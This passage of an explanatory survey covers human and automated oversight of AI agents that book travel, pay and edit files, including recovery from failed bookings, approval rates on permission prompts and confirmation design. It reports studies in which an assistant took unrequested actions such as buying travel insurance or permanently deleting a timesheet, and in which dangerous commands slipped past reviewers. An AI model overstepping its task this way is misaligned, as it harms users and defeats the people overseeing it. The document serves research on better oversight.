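In Perera and colleagues' hardest test, an agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so the agent had to cancel the first two. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC succeeded in two of three runs and SagaLLM in one. An ordinary agent never succeeded, even with instructions on how to recover. With GPT-5.4, a newer model, every system failed all three runs. Three runs are too few to rank the systems, and the researchers had to repair SagaLLM's published code to test it. But recovery was clearly unreliable,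 even in a simulation where every booking had a matching cancellation.

Recovery can also go wrong. When SagaLLM ran without its limits on a scheduling task in which a machine failed permanently, it kept making new plans and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before stopping. With real bookings, each compensation might have incurred a fee. Operators should therefore cap compensations as well as ordinary actions.

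If RAC can't find a compensation for a tool, it assumes the tool had no side effects. In the Lisbon case, it could report a successful recovery while the colleague still expects a visitor. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes a safer rule that any policy permitting a write action must also state how to compensate for it. If no compensation exists, the operator can require a person to approve the action.

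### Do people catch wrong actions?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

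An automated check by a second model blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught six that it missed, so using both would have blocked only 89.6%. Anthropic, which sells the product, reported these results to explain why it had made the automated check the default. The testers also had nothing of their own at stake, whereas a customer approving a £240 payment might read more carefully.

A study of everyday tasks found better results, but people still made many mistakes. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of emails and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as buying travel insurance or permanently deleting an old work timesheet. People who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of these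 seven. They most often approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which some of them may have wanted. Excluding that call, they approved about 32%.

Yan also let some participants set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. More unrequested actions were carried out than when people decided on every action. The rules reduced prompts from 18 to about 11 but mostly postponed the decisions.

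Watching an agent work does not guarantee a correct result. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people supervising an agent that operates a computer still got the wrong result in one of nine attempts at the first task, five of ten at the second and ten of twelve at the third. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users have to check the agent's work while pursuing their own goal, and often can't keep up with both.

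Fewer confirmation prompts should help people stay attentive, but limiting them to actions that are hard to reverse may not reduce the number much. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless conversations and found that their reversibility guard would have produced 1,904 prompts, compared with 1,895 for a guard that required confirmation before every write. Their guard required confirmation for anything it couldn't restore exactly. An operator could reduce the number by letting the agent act without confirmation when the effects are easy to compensate for, up to a daily cap.

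The timing of checks matters too. Participants in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) wanted checkpoints partway through a task, because checking only at the end meant searching the whole history for an error. But one said that if they had to check every step, doing the task themselves would be easier. For the Lisbon trip, a good time for the agent to ask is just before it pays for the flight.

### What a confirmation should show

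A vague review prompt makes an agent's mistakes harder for users to catch. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 of those 105, the prompt was uninformative, for example because it showed a command without its effect on the user's files.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) compares four kinds of prompt. Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about actions that broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, a user wants to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent has attached raw invoice rows. The recipient and file name look fine, so the reviewer needs to know where the file's contents came from to catch the error.

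| Prompt shows | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Details, user's instructions and full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| Same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Prompts with more information were associated with fewer unsafe approvals, but also with extra time and a few more wrongly rejected requests. The benefit of stating the consequence is less certain. After adjustment, it reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. About a quarter of the unsafe actions still got through with the best prompt.

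For the Lisbon flight, a useful confirmation might read:

> You would pay £240 for one seat from Manchester to Lisbon on Friday at 14:05. The airline quoted this price at 10:42 today. If you cancel later, you will lose £60. Your hotel is not confirmed yet.

The last sentence is the most likely to change the customer's mind, and a prompt that described only the payment would leave it out. The time lets the customer notice an outdated price. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also suggests that the prompt show whether the user can recover from an action. The software should fill in these facts from its own records, as Hossain and colleagues recommend, because an agent that has misunderstood the booking would probably describe it wrongly too.

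### Handing the decision to a person

An employee who only clicks "approve" or "reject" may develop the same habits as a customer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an alternative in Amazon's Bedrock Agents called return of control, which lets a person change the details of an action or add information before it runs. This is useful when the proposed action is nearly right. For example, an employee could reduce a refund to the correct amount instead of having to approve too much or refuse the customer entirely.

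The employee also needs the evidence, or the customer will have to explain everything again. For the Lisbon trip, the handover should include:

- the customer's request in the original words, and the budget
- the completed bookings, with confirmation numbers and prices
- the hotel's rejection message and the time it arrived
- the cost and deadline for cancelling each booking
- the email to the colleague, and whether anyone has corrected it
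- anything the agent could not establish, such as whether the customer would accept another hotel.

The agent's recommendation should come after this evidence, so that the employee doesn't simply accept it. The operator can also measure whether its reviewers are paying attention by repeating Anthropic's experiment and occasionally sending them a wrong request that the software will never carry out. If they catch only a small share of these requests, sending them more cases will add delay without improving safety much.

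### Keeping the records needed for repair

Somebody may discover an error days after the conversation ends. To repair it, the operator needs to know what the agent did, which facts it relied on and how to reverse each step. Chang and Geng's system saves confirmation numbers, prices, cancellation deadlines and the links between bookings. A log entry made before each call also helps if the connection fails. It shows that a payment may have gone through, so the agent can check with the airline and avoid paying twice.

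In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) argue that operators should be able to trace each outside commitment back to the stored information that authorised it. Suppose an airline finds that its agent used an outdated refund page for two days. If each refund record includes the page's version, the airline can find every affected customer. Otherwise, it would have to reread all the conversations.

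Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions and call rollback the rarest capability. They also argue that existing evaluations can't score this kind of control. For example, τ-Banking grades only the final database, so an agent that saves a cancellation deadline gets the same score as one that doesn't, even though only the first gives the bank an easy way to repair a mistake. Ding and colleagues propose a test that grades recovery as well as answers.
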